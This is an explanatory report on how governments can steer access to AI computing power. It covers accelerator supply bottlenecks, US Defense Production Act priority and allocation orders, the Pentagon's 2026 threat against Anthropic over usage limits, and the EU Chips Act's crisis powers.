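# How governments can direct computing power for AI: priority orders, reserved chip production and industrial incentives

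## Why would a government decide who gets computing power?

Computing power, or compute, is the processing power developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations AI requires. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for drawing images. For several years customers have wanted more accelerators than the industry can make, so suppliers choose whom to serve first. Their choices help determine which companies, universities and countries can build advanced AI.

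Governments have begun to influence who gets computing power and when. Some have legal powers to put one customer's order ahead of everyone else's. Others allocate time on publicly funded computers, or attach conditions to subsidies for chip factories. These measures fall under different areas of public law: emergency supply, science funding, trade and industrial subsidy.

### From design to data centre

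The four largest designers of accelerators are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, all American. None of them owns a factory that could make the chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC's factories, called fabs, print the circuits onto wafers, silicon discs that each hold many chips. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to an estimate cited in *When Chips Run Short* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields.

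The processor needs memory that can supply data as fast as it can use it. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and memory, so TSMC joins them on a thin layer of silicon wiring in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

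Most servers built with finished accelerators go to very large buyers. Nvidia reported data-centre sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Hyperscale customers, the operators of the biggest cloud data centres, bought $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Cloud companies keep some of the machines for their own AI work and rent out the rest. A start-up or university that rents therefore waits for its cloud provider, which waits for Nvidia, which in turn waits for TSMC and SK Hynix.

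The main bottleneck in this supply chain has shifted. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates who consumed each component in each quarter. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, which eased the shortage, and memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025, the same four companies consumed almost all of the world's HBM supply. Processor wafers were less of a constraint. AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so a designer that needed more could outbid the makers of phone and PC chips.

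That slack had shrunk by late 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's two most advanced processes and its CoWoS lines were all in short supply in the third quarter. TSMC was also reallocating its capacity. Nvidia and Apple still held the largest shares, but Amazon's chip unit had gained some. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* also reported shortages of optical components and circuit boards. The memory shortage looks likely to last longest. SK Hynix expects it to continue through 2030, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

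Chips are also useless without electricity. In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, named power as one of the industry's bottlenecks, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*. A government that moves a buyer up the queue for accelerators does not speed up the buyer's grid connection.

### Why money alone may not buy a place in the queue

High prices do part of the rationing. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% above the year before, and its operating margin reached 80%. Managers told investors on the earnings call that, even at those prices, customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). If prices alone rationed supply, they would rise until customers asked for no more than the company could produce.

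Long contracts can commit a memory maker's output years before it is produced. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits to make their orders firm. Counting deals still under negotiation, the company regards its main memory products as effectively sold out through 2029. A fab costs billions and takes years to build, so the supplier wants to know that someone will buy the output, while customers want to know that memory will arrive when their processors do.

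Nvidia does the same with its own suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has secured around 650,000 CoWoS wafers, roughly half of TSMC's projected output for 2026. This is one analyst firm's estimate, based partly on industry conversations, but if it is roughly right, every other designer of a complex accelerator is competing for the other half.

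A place in the queue is therefore worth something in addition to the chips themselves. Part of its value is the difference between the contract price and what the next buyer would pay. The rest comes from getting the chips sooner. Better accelerators appear every year or two, so a chip that arrives eighteen months late is worth less to the customer than one that arrives on time. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines in them. Others have asked for shorter memory stacks, which let them build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory.

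In late 2026, a newcomer with plenty of cash can bid for whatever these contracts leave over, or rent computing power from a company that holds one. A government that moves the newcomer up the queue gives it earlier access, which a cash grant might not buy, but makes the buyers it displaces wait longer.

### How much compute a training run needs

The usual unit for granting computer time is the GPU-hour, one accelerator used for one hour. Researchers measure training itself in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. To convert, take an accelerator that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second and multiply by the 3,600 seconds in an hour:

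4×10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4×10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

That rate is about 40% of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Newer accelerators are several times faster, so how much computing a grant of GPU-hours provides depends on the chip.

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, so a legal threshold is a more reliable reference point than an estimate for any one model. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the rate above, a training run of that size needs about 70 million GPU-hours, or 100,000 accelerators running continuously for 29 days. The largest runs of 2026 probably far exceed the threshold. A university with 1,000 such accelerators would need almost eight years to reach it. A grant of one million GPU-hours, which would be generous for an academic project, would provide about 1.4%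 of the GPU-hours needed.

Scale matters when judging policy, because a programme can transform what academic researchers can do without affecting which frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable systems of their time) pull ahead.

### The reasons governments give

Defence is the oldest reason. A ministry that needs chips for weapons or intelligence work competes with cloud companies that order years ahead, and it may not be able to wait. The EU's planned crisis rules for chips count defence and security among the "critical sectors" whose needs could justify an intervention, along with energy, health and digital infrastructure.

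A second concern is dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Chips Act 2.0, reports that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. The Commission worries that other countries could restrict those supplies or attach conditions to them. This dependence also limits what government orders can achieve, because a government can give orders only to companies within its legal reach. The Commission does not expect even pilot production at its planned leading-edge plant before 2030.

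The argument for research access is different because it concerns work that the market underpays. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that universities and non-profit groups struggle to get enough compute when they bid against rich companies. They also note the objection that many economists would rather give people money than goods, since recipients know best what to buy. This objection is strongest when anyone with money can rent an accelerator at the going rate, and it weakens as more of the supply is committed to five-year contracts.

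Safety is the newest reason. A government could give compute to people who work on defences against AI-enabled attacks, or withhold it from projects it considers reckless. So far researchers have argued for this more strongly than officials have. The Commission names two problems that its proposal should solve, overdependence on other countries and poor preparation for crises, but not AI safety.

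### Where the idea of allocating compute came from

Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of the idea that governments could decide who gets computing power. The 19 authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, credit Tim Hwang's 2018 work as among the first to draw attention to the role of compute in governing AI. Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy, accelerators are physical objects that owners can keep others from using and inspectors can count. Large clusters are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let policymakers see who is building what, enforce rules, and steer progress by changing which actors and projects get chips. They call the last of these "allocation". In US supply law, the word has a narrower meaning: a decision on how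 to divide a scarce good among its users, separate from the question of who comes first.

The authors give four aims a government might have in allocating computing power: to help beneficial projects, to spread access within and between countries, to change the overall pace of AI progress, and to pool resources in a joint international project. They disagree about which of these, if any, would be wise.

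Their most ambitious proposal is a "compute reserve" to control the pace of AI progress. A public body, national or international, would buy most or all of the leading accelerators at market value, then resell them or rent them out at a rate of its choosing. They propose this instead of a simple quota on chip production, which would raise prices, discourage investment in new fabs and give the government no say in who receives the chips. In one illustration, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If it judges that progress is outrunning society's ability to adapt, it releases half of what buyers ordered and holds the rest for at least another six months.

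The paper acknowledges that such a reserve would need a great deal of capital, push up prices and hold chips that lose value in storage, and that it might give its operators too much power. The capital needed has grown since the paper was written. Half of six months' data-centre orders from NVIDIA alone would come to about $108 billion at its autumn 2026 sales rate, including networking equipment.

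Later work adds detail that the 2024 paper lacked. Epoch AI's estimates show which components are scarce and how few buyers take them, and therefore where a priority order or reserved production would have an effect. The Chips Act 2.0 proposal sets out whom the Commission could give orders to and under what conditions, although it is meant to address shortages in hospitals, power grids and similar services, not to steer AI development.

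### Five kinds of tool

The measures that governments use or propose fall into five kinds.

| Kind of tool | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serve first | Issues a priority order, which a supplier must fill before its other orders | Orders under the US Defense Production Act |
| Reserve | Secures a stated part of a supplier's future output, by contract or by law (a capacity reservation) | A fixed number of a fab's wafers each month |
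| Ration public machines | Decides who gets time on computers that public money paid for | EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme |
| Favour domestic buyers | Makes sellers offer chips at home before they export them (a right of first refusal) | A rule that holds back exports while domestic orders wait |
| Pay with conditions | Gives subsidies, or promises to buy future output (a purchase commitment), in return for duties called access conditions | A factory grant whose recipient agrees to accept priority orders |

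These kinds of intervention overlap in practice. Under the Chips Act 2.0 proposal, a subsidy can be the legal basis for a priority order, because a company can receive public money on the condition that it accepts such orders.

These measures also differ in how much they compel companies. A government that allocates time on its own computer is using its own property, and a subsidy is a deal that a company can turn down. Priority orders and domestic-preference rules bind companies whether or not they agree. A reservation can be voluntary or compulsory, depending on whether the government bought the capacity or a statute set it aside.

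Priority orders differ most clearly from ordinary purchases. Suppose a ministry wants to buy 10,000 accelerators. In an ordinary purchase, the seller may refuse, and if it accepts, the ministry waits behind earlier customers. A seller that let the ministry jump ahead could owe those customers damages for late delivery. Under the EU proposal, as Freshfields describes it, the supplier has to accept a priority order, which overrides its other obligations under contracts and public law. The supplier is not liable to customers whose orders it fails to fulfill because of the priority order. If it disobeys the order, it faces penalties of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for every working day of delay.

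The same proposal would let the Commission buy chips on behalf of several member states. Freshfields calls this joint purchasing "not a sovereign intervention instrument", because it only pools the buyers' bargaining power. The Commission would still have to find a willing seller, and customers already in the queue would keep their contractual rights. Under a priority order, by contrast, those customers lose their place and the supplier owes them nothing for the delay.

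## What can a US president order suppliers to do?

The EU has only proposed priority orders, but the United States has had them since September 1950, when Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) to supply the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the president decide which orders suppliers fill first and, on stricter conditions, how they divide scarce goods among customers. The other two parts still in force are Title III, which lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII, which, among other things, lets it gather information from industry.

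Congress has widened the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, Russell told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor (*Defense Production Act*, 2025). Presidents have used the Act to expand missile production and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), to speed up deliveries of baby formula. Calling AI chips a defense need would be a modest step by comparison.

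### Three powers in one section

The president's main powers over suppliers are in section 4511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. The best-known power lets him require a supplier to perform any contract, except an employment contract, that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other contracts.

The section also lets the president require anyone "he finds to be capable" of doing the work to accept the government's order, because priority would have little effect if suppliers could refuse. The supplier still gets paid.

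The president can allocate, or divide up, materials, services and facilities even if nobody has placed an order, in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the system for industrial goods, lists three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders (the US name for priority orders) that have not yet arrived. A directive requires a company to do something or to stop doing it. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific defence use.

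A set-aside for accelerators might require Nvidia to reserve a tenth of its output each quarter. None of these forms is a very good fit for the "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues proposed. An allotment limits how much can go to uses that promote national defence, so using one to cap commercial training runs would require a broad reading of the rule.

### When the president must make findings first

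Congress barred the president from using any of the three powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" until he has made two findings. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and "essential to the national defense". The second is that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without a "significant dislocation" of the material's normal distribution among civilian buyers, severe enough to "create appreciable hardship".

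A rated order for a few thousand accelerators does not control the general distribution of accelerators, so it needs no finding. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents the findings as a condition for using Title I at all, which goes beyond the statute's wording. The statute's history also supports a narrower requirement. In 1953 Congress kept priorities and allocation for defence production and largely gave them up for the civilian market, except where defence shortages would otherwise cause hardship there.

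Commerce's rule, the eCFR's *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market*, applies the test only to allocation. The Commerce Secretary must put the findings in writing, and the president must approve them. If agencies placed rated orders for nine-tenths of Nvidia's output, they would arguably be controlling the general distribution of accelerators, and the statute would then require findings even though Commerce's rule would not.

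The required findings are easy to write. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), signed in July, covers scrap containing critical minerals. It restates both statutory tests almost word for word and gives no figures for supply, defence demand or hardship. A determination about AI accelerators could be just as short.

### What a supplier must do with a rated order

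Commerce's detailed rules, called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, are in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security decide which programmes qualify for ratings in their own fields, and Commerce can grant rating authority in individual cases. A valid order must include a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), a signature and a statement that it is "certified for national defense use".

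Priority orders are rated either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of every unrated order, whether from a company or the government, according to *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025) by SkyWater Technology, an American chip foundry. A DX order, which the Pentagon reserves for a few of its most urgent programmes, also goes ahead of DO orders.

When two orders of the same rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first, even if the supplier received it later, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Government’s Power to Direct Priority of Deliveries* (2021). SkyWater instead summarizes the rule as "first in, first out", which is simpler but can give a different result.

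A supplier cannot refuse a rated order because it is busy with unrated ones. It must reject the requested date if it could not deliver in time even after postponing unrated orders, or if the new order would delay an earlier rated order of equal or higher rank. It then has to offer the earliest date it can meet. It may refuse outright if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Commerce can override a refusal on either of these last two grounds.

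Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a company may refuse to sell an item that it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production that it sold in that time, whichever is greater. This rule matters particularly for AI because several large companies design accelerators partly for their own data centres. A cloud company that sold 30% of its in-house accelerators would have to accept rated orders for up to 30% of production, and could keep the rest.

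The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. The government cannot set the price either, because a separate section of the Act bars price controls unless Congress authorises them.

A company with a rated order must also use the same rating when it buys the parts and services it needs to fill that order, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs. Russell reported that this duty was not always understood by companies with rated orders from the Defense Department or the health department, or by the government's own programme offices. Most shortages in AI hardware are further back in the supply chain than the first supplier, so a rating that stops there does not relieve them.

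Customers who lose their place in the queue cannot recover damages from the supplier. Section 4557 protects anyone who complies with an order under the Act from liability for the direct and indirect results of complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, but the maximum fine is $10,000, less than the price of one top accelerator. By comparison, the EU's proposed penalty could cost Nvidia up to about $19 million for each day of delay, based on its autumn 2026 revenue. The American rule has force because those responsible could face a year in prison and the government can seek a court injunction.

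### An example: 20,000 accelerators out of 100,000

Suppose an American chip designer will deliver 100,000 accelerators this quarter and has promised 60,000 to a cloud company, 30,000 to an AI developer and 10,000 to a group of universities. None of these orders is rated. The Energy Department then places a DO order for 20,000, due by the end of the quarter, for a weapons laboratory.

The designer sells this product to others, so it has to accept the order. The rules require rescheduling only when the delivery date demands it, so the designer could leave its other customers' orders alone if it had the chips in stock or could run an extra shift. Here it can do neither, so the laboratory gets 20,000 accelerators and the other customers share 80,000.

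The Defense Production Act rules do not specify how a seller must divide the supply left after priority orders among its other customers. The Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law in force in nearly every state, requires the division to be "fair and reasonable", which leaves the seller some choice. A chip designer could, for example, cut every customer's supply by a fifth or try to protect its biggest customer.

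| Buyer | Promised | Everyone loses a fifth | Biggest customer protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory (rated) | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Cloud company | 60,000 | 48,000 | 60,000 |
| AI developer | 30,000 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Universities | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

The universities might persuade a court that the second division was unfair, but only after months without chips. An agency that places a rated order is served first, but the supplier largely decides whose orders are delayed as a result, and it has a commercial reason to protect the customers who buy the most.

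How long the other customers wait depends on the same choice. At 100,000 accelerators a quarter, the designer makes about 1,100 a day, so 20,000 take about 18 days to make. If the designer moves the whole queue back, every later delivery slips by up to 18 days, and the delay lasts until output grows or a customer cancels. If one customer bears the whole loss and later quarters are sold out, that customer could wait much longer.

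Accelerators due this quarter are mostly in production already, so the designer would fill much of the order by diverting chips meant for other customers. For a rated order due next year, the priority rating on parts would matter more. If each accelerator carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 20,000 accelerators need 160,000 stacks. The designer would have to place a rated order for any stacks it bought from Micron, the American memory maker, and Micron would have to fill that order ahead of unrated orders from rival designers, which could slow those rivals down.

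Title I binds only companies in the United States, so the chain of priority orders stops at the border. The designer can only ask TSMC's fabs in Taiwan to make its wafers first, or SK Hynix and Samsung to send memory from South Korea. The Pentagon has security-of-supply arrangements with some allied governments, including South Korea's, but these rely on foreign companies' voluntary cooperation. A rated order can reach TSMC's plants in Arizona, but much of the memory and packaging work that their wafers still need is done in Asia.

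A rated order placed this quarter would therefore mostly change who gets the 100,000 accelerators that already exist or are on their way, and would do little to increase that number.

### Cloud time and private companies

An agency may prefer to rent accelerators rather than own them. Title I covers services and facilities as well as goods, and cloud time plausibly falls under both. The Act defines services to include work incidental to the use of an industrial resource, and facilities to include buildings and the services that go with using them. According to law professor Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), agencies already put priority ratings on software and IT services.

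A rated order for 10,000 accelerators over 30 days would take 7.2 million GPU-hours from a provider's other customers. This would be easier to reverse than diverting a shipment, because those customers could use the machines again afterward.

The law is less clear when a president wants to decide how a cloud company divides its capacity among civilian customers. The statute requires findings before the president controls the distribution of a "material" in the civilian market, but this requirement doesn't mention services or facilities. A government lawyer could plausibly argue that allocating cloud hours therefore needs no findings. The cloud company could also plausibly argue that findings are required, because the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to the use of goods, and time on an accelerator is such a service.

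The simplest way for a private AI company to get a rating for its own purchases is through a rated government contract. A company that has agreed to build a model for the Pentagon under such a contract must use the rating to buy the accelerators it needs for that job. It may not order more than it needs or ask for delivery earlier than the job requires, so it could not lawfully use the rating to equip its commercial business. This limit would be hard to enforce if the same cluster trained both the military model and the commercial one.

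Contractors that run government laboratories can already receive rating authority. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an order approved in August, sets out how the department is to pass it to them.

Section 4511 also lets a president prioritise orders that he thinks promote the national defence, even when the government isn't the buyer. If he decided that one company's training run served national defence, then under the text he could put that company's chip orders ahead of its competitors'. Commerce could do this through its existing rating authorisations, which let a named party place rated orders.

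### How often agencies use these powers

The US government routinely uses priority ratings. Russell counted more than 2.5 million from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, or roughly a thousand a day. Nearly all supported military purchases such as aircraft and ship parts. The Department of Homeland Security placed about 1,500, almost half of them for supplies after natural disasters, and the Departments of Agriculture and Transportation reported none.

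The total is a rough estimate that Defense Department officials gave GAO, based on the number of prime contracts they had awarded. It also does not measure how often other customers had to wait, because a rating displaces another customer only when the supplier cannot meet every delivery date.

The government rarely uses allocation. During the Korean War, it used allocation to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces cited by Rozenshtein, found that the government had barely used it since. GAO's seven years of data contain one allocation order, which the health department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) carried out from April 2020 to June 2021 to control the distribution of protective equipment and other scarce medical supplies during the pandemic.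 In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had not issued an allocation order in more than a decade.

That changed on August 6, 2026, when the bureau followed the president's July finding on mineral scrap with a directive. It bars exports, without the bureau's permission, of tungsten scrap and "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. The directive took effect on August 27 and runs for a year unless the bureau extends it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

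Black mass is very different from accelerators, but the case shows how quickly the procedure can work, with a binding order on private sellers coming four weeks after the president's finding. Baker's description was accurate when Rozenshtein cited it in February, and it still holds for advanced technology. But an accelerator order would no longer have to revive a procedure that Commerce had left unused for years.

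### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The most serious attempt to use Title I against an AI company was over a model's terms of use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had accepted those limits when it signed. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

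The government had used the Act on AI before, but less forcefully. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used Title VII to require developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. Hegseth appeared to be threatening to use Title I, which would have compelled Anthropic to carry out a government order.

In an analysis published the day after the meeting, Rozenshtein argued that the Pentagon's authority depended on what it was asking for. Title I clearly allows it to get the same Claude as every other customer, only sooner, but the law is much less certain if it wanted something Anthropic did not sell.

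Removing the limits from the contract falls between the two. The Pentagon could argue that this changes only the terms of sale, not the model. But suppliers may refuse a buyer who will not accept their regular terms, although Commerce can override the refusal. The Pentagon could also use the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a product it offers to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language favours the government, and he quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who saw no "slam dunk" for either side.

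Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards would look much more like a new product. According to Baker, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can use the Act to force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and it did not. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when agencies claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording, supports his view. The government's best textual reply is probably the word "capable", since a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. In its guide for contractors, however, FEMA is more cautious than in the view Baker attributes to it. It tells businesses to accept a rated order if they normally sell the item and can meet the delivery terms.

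The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position. But forcing a company to retrain its model would have raised free-speech questions that no court has settled.

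No court ruled on any of this under the Act. When the deadline passed, the Pentagon used a different power to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Other AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Baker argues more generally that officials can often get what they want by mentioning the Act.

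An order for ordinary accelerators or standard cloud time would raise few of these doubts, because the supplier already sells the product. The government therefore has a stronger legal basis for directing who gets compute than for directing what an AI company builds.

### An Act with an expiry date

Congress has always put a time limit on the Act. It has renewed the expiring provisions at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count, but the powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then passed two short extensions, the second of which ran to September 30, 2026.

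The Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (H.R. 6500), a stopgap funding bill, almost certainly extended the Defense Production Act's powers past that date. The president signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and it funds federal agencies through December 11. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), dated August 2, includes a section entitled "Extension of Defense Production Act of 1950". The president invoked that Act again on October 22, three weeks after the old expiry date. The draft's preceding sections extend other programmes to December 11, 2026, so the Defense Production Act's powers very probably end that day too. That would leave Congress six days, as of December 5, to prevent another lapse.

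Some powers and protections would survive a lapse of the Act. The protection from liability is permanent. The president's power to direct materials, equipment and services towards domestic energy supplies is too, because Congress separated it from the Act's expiry in 1975. That could matter to data centres waiting for power equipment, although the president would first have to make separate findings about energy. The rating system also draws on the Military Selective Service Act, which has no such expiry date, so the Pentagon could keep using some ratings. Commerce's authority under that law covers materials and facilities but not services, so it is a weaker basis for ordering cloud time.

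A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, but narrow Title I. The president currently only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill, he could use the priority power only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one.

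The new condition might restrain a president less than it appears to, because he can declare a national emergency on his own authority, including one about AI or chip supply. But he would have to do so publicly and give reasons that Congress and the courts could examine. A threat like Hegseth's, made in a meeting with a three-day deadline, would have required a declared emergency. The condition could cause more difficulty for everyday procurement, because most of the 2.5 million ratings that GAO counted supported ordinary military purchases. Under the bill, the Pentagon would have to connect such purchases to a declared emergency or give up the rating.

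## What can the European Union order when chips run short?

The EU has been able to issue priority orders since its first Chips Act took effect in September 2023, so it does not need the Chips Act 2.0 to do so. Article 26 of the first Act lets the European Commission require certain chipmakers to accept an order and fill it before their other work. This power is much narrower than the American one because it exists only during a declared shortage and mostly binds companies that have asked for a special status or taken public money.

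### What is law now and what is proposed

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on June 3, would repeal the 2023 Act but keep its crisis powers almost word for word under new article numbers. The definition of a crisis, the three emergency tools and the penalties for refusing a priority order would stay the same.

The proposal would mainly change who has to obey the Commission's orders. Today the Commission can send them to recognised "integrated production facilities" and "open EU foundries", which are factories that make chips for unrelated companies. The proposal would replace both with a broader status, the "European semiconductor technology initiative", which makers of materials and circuit boards could also seek. It would also add "strategic projects", large ventures that usually involve several member states. Factories that already have a status under the 2023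 Act would keep it, and remain under the old rules, until it expires.

The Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, have an equal say on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's summary of the file, *Chips Act 2.0*. The proposal has gone to the Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), a briefing last updated on November 20. Freshfields thinks that requiring more companies to comply could be one of the more contested parts. The 2023 Act applies until both institutions agree on a text.

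### The test for a crisis

Article 39 of the proposal, like Article 23 of the 2023 Act, requires a shortage to meet two conditions to count as a "semiconductor crisis".

1. Serious disruptions in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade in chips within the EU, are causing significant shortages of chips or of the products and materials needed to make them.
2. The shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use, badly enough to seriously harm how those sectors function.

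A shortage that stops hospitals from repairing their scanners might meet the second condition, but one that only delays new phones would not. Freshfields points out that neither text defines "serious", "significant" or "essential", which leaves the Commission a lot of room for interpretation.

A boom in demand might count as a disruption, because the Commission's explanatory memorandum attributes past disruptions partly to a "persistent structural mismatch between supply and demand". If it does, an AI boom could satisfy the first condition even if no event such as an earthquake or a blockade had cut supply.

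The Commission has to assess both conditions, weigh the good and bad effects of declaring a crisis, and consult the European Semiconductor Board, which includes every member state. It may ask the Council to declare a crisis only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence", and even then it can choose not to. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Parliament receives a report at least every three months but has no vote.

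The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it more than once. Every emergency measure ends as soon as the stage does. Advanced chips take months to make, so a priority order placed late in the crisis stage could lapse before the factory fills it.

The European Commission listed the creation of the crisis mechanism among the results of the 2023 Act, but did not list any use of it. The Commission held a first simulation exercise with the member states in 2025 and plans to publish detailed crisis procedures by the second quarter of 2027.

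### Questions before orders

Under the 2023 Act, companies can decline to answer the Commission's questions until the Council has activated the crisis stage. The proposal would make answers compulsory earlier, once the Commission sees a risk of serious disruption and has consulted the Board. The Commission could send these early requests to any company in the chip value chain that sells products or services in the EU. It could therefore require Nvidia and SK Hynix to explain their supply situation, but it could not order either of them to deliver anything.

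Companies could avoid individual requests by joining a new data-sharing platform, which would model the supply chain and warn its members of shortages. Recognised production facilities would have to join.

During a crisis, the Commission may ask companies about their production capacity and bottlenecks. A recital in the law's preamble mentions stocks at home and abroad, delivery times, and expected output over the next three months at each EU factory. The answers would show the Commission which factories could fill an order. A company that gives false or late answers, intentionally or through gross negligence, faces a fine of up to €300,000, which is very little for a large chipmaker.

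### Who has to accept a priority-rated order

Article 42 of the proposal covers recognised initiatives and strategic projects. Companies seek these statuses for benefits such as a 12-month limit on permit procedures and, for many projects, preferential access to publicly supported pilot production lines. In return, companies must be ready to put the Commission's orders first during a crisis.

An applicant for initiative status must also give an assurance that no foreign government's demands would undermine its ability to fill EU orders. If the Commission later withdraws the status, the company must still accept orders until the date the status was originally due to end. This prevents a company from using the faster permits to build its factory and then escaping the duty by losing its status.

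Foreign-owned factories can qualify for initiative status. The proposal reserves that status for "domestic" companies, but defines "domestic" to include companies whose owners are based in any country that has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are all parties to it.

The Commission may also send priority orders to any chip company that accepted this possibility when it received public support. A subsidy without such a term creates no duty to accept the orders, so how many subsidised companies this power covers depends largely on what national governments write into their grant agreements.

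### Who benefits, and when the Commission must hold back

A priority-rated order must help a company that operates in a critical sector or supplies one, and whose activities the shortage has disrupted or threatens to disrupt. The company must have been unable to avoid the problem despite taking sensible precautions. The Commission can ask for evidence, and the recitals mention the company's purchasing practices and existing stockpiles. A manufacturer that relied on a single supplier and kept no stock might not qualify.

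The Commission may use these orders only as a last resort. It has to consult the Board and let the chipmaker comment on whether the order is feasible. It must also consider the cost of rearranging production and set a deadline.

The Commission cannot issue an order that the factory could not fill even by putting it first, or one that would place an unreasonable burden on the company and cause it particular hardship, for example by threatening its survival. A recital excludes products that the factory does not supply, so the Commission could not order a maker of car chips to start producing accelerators.

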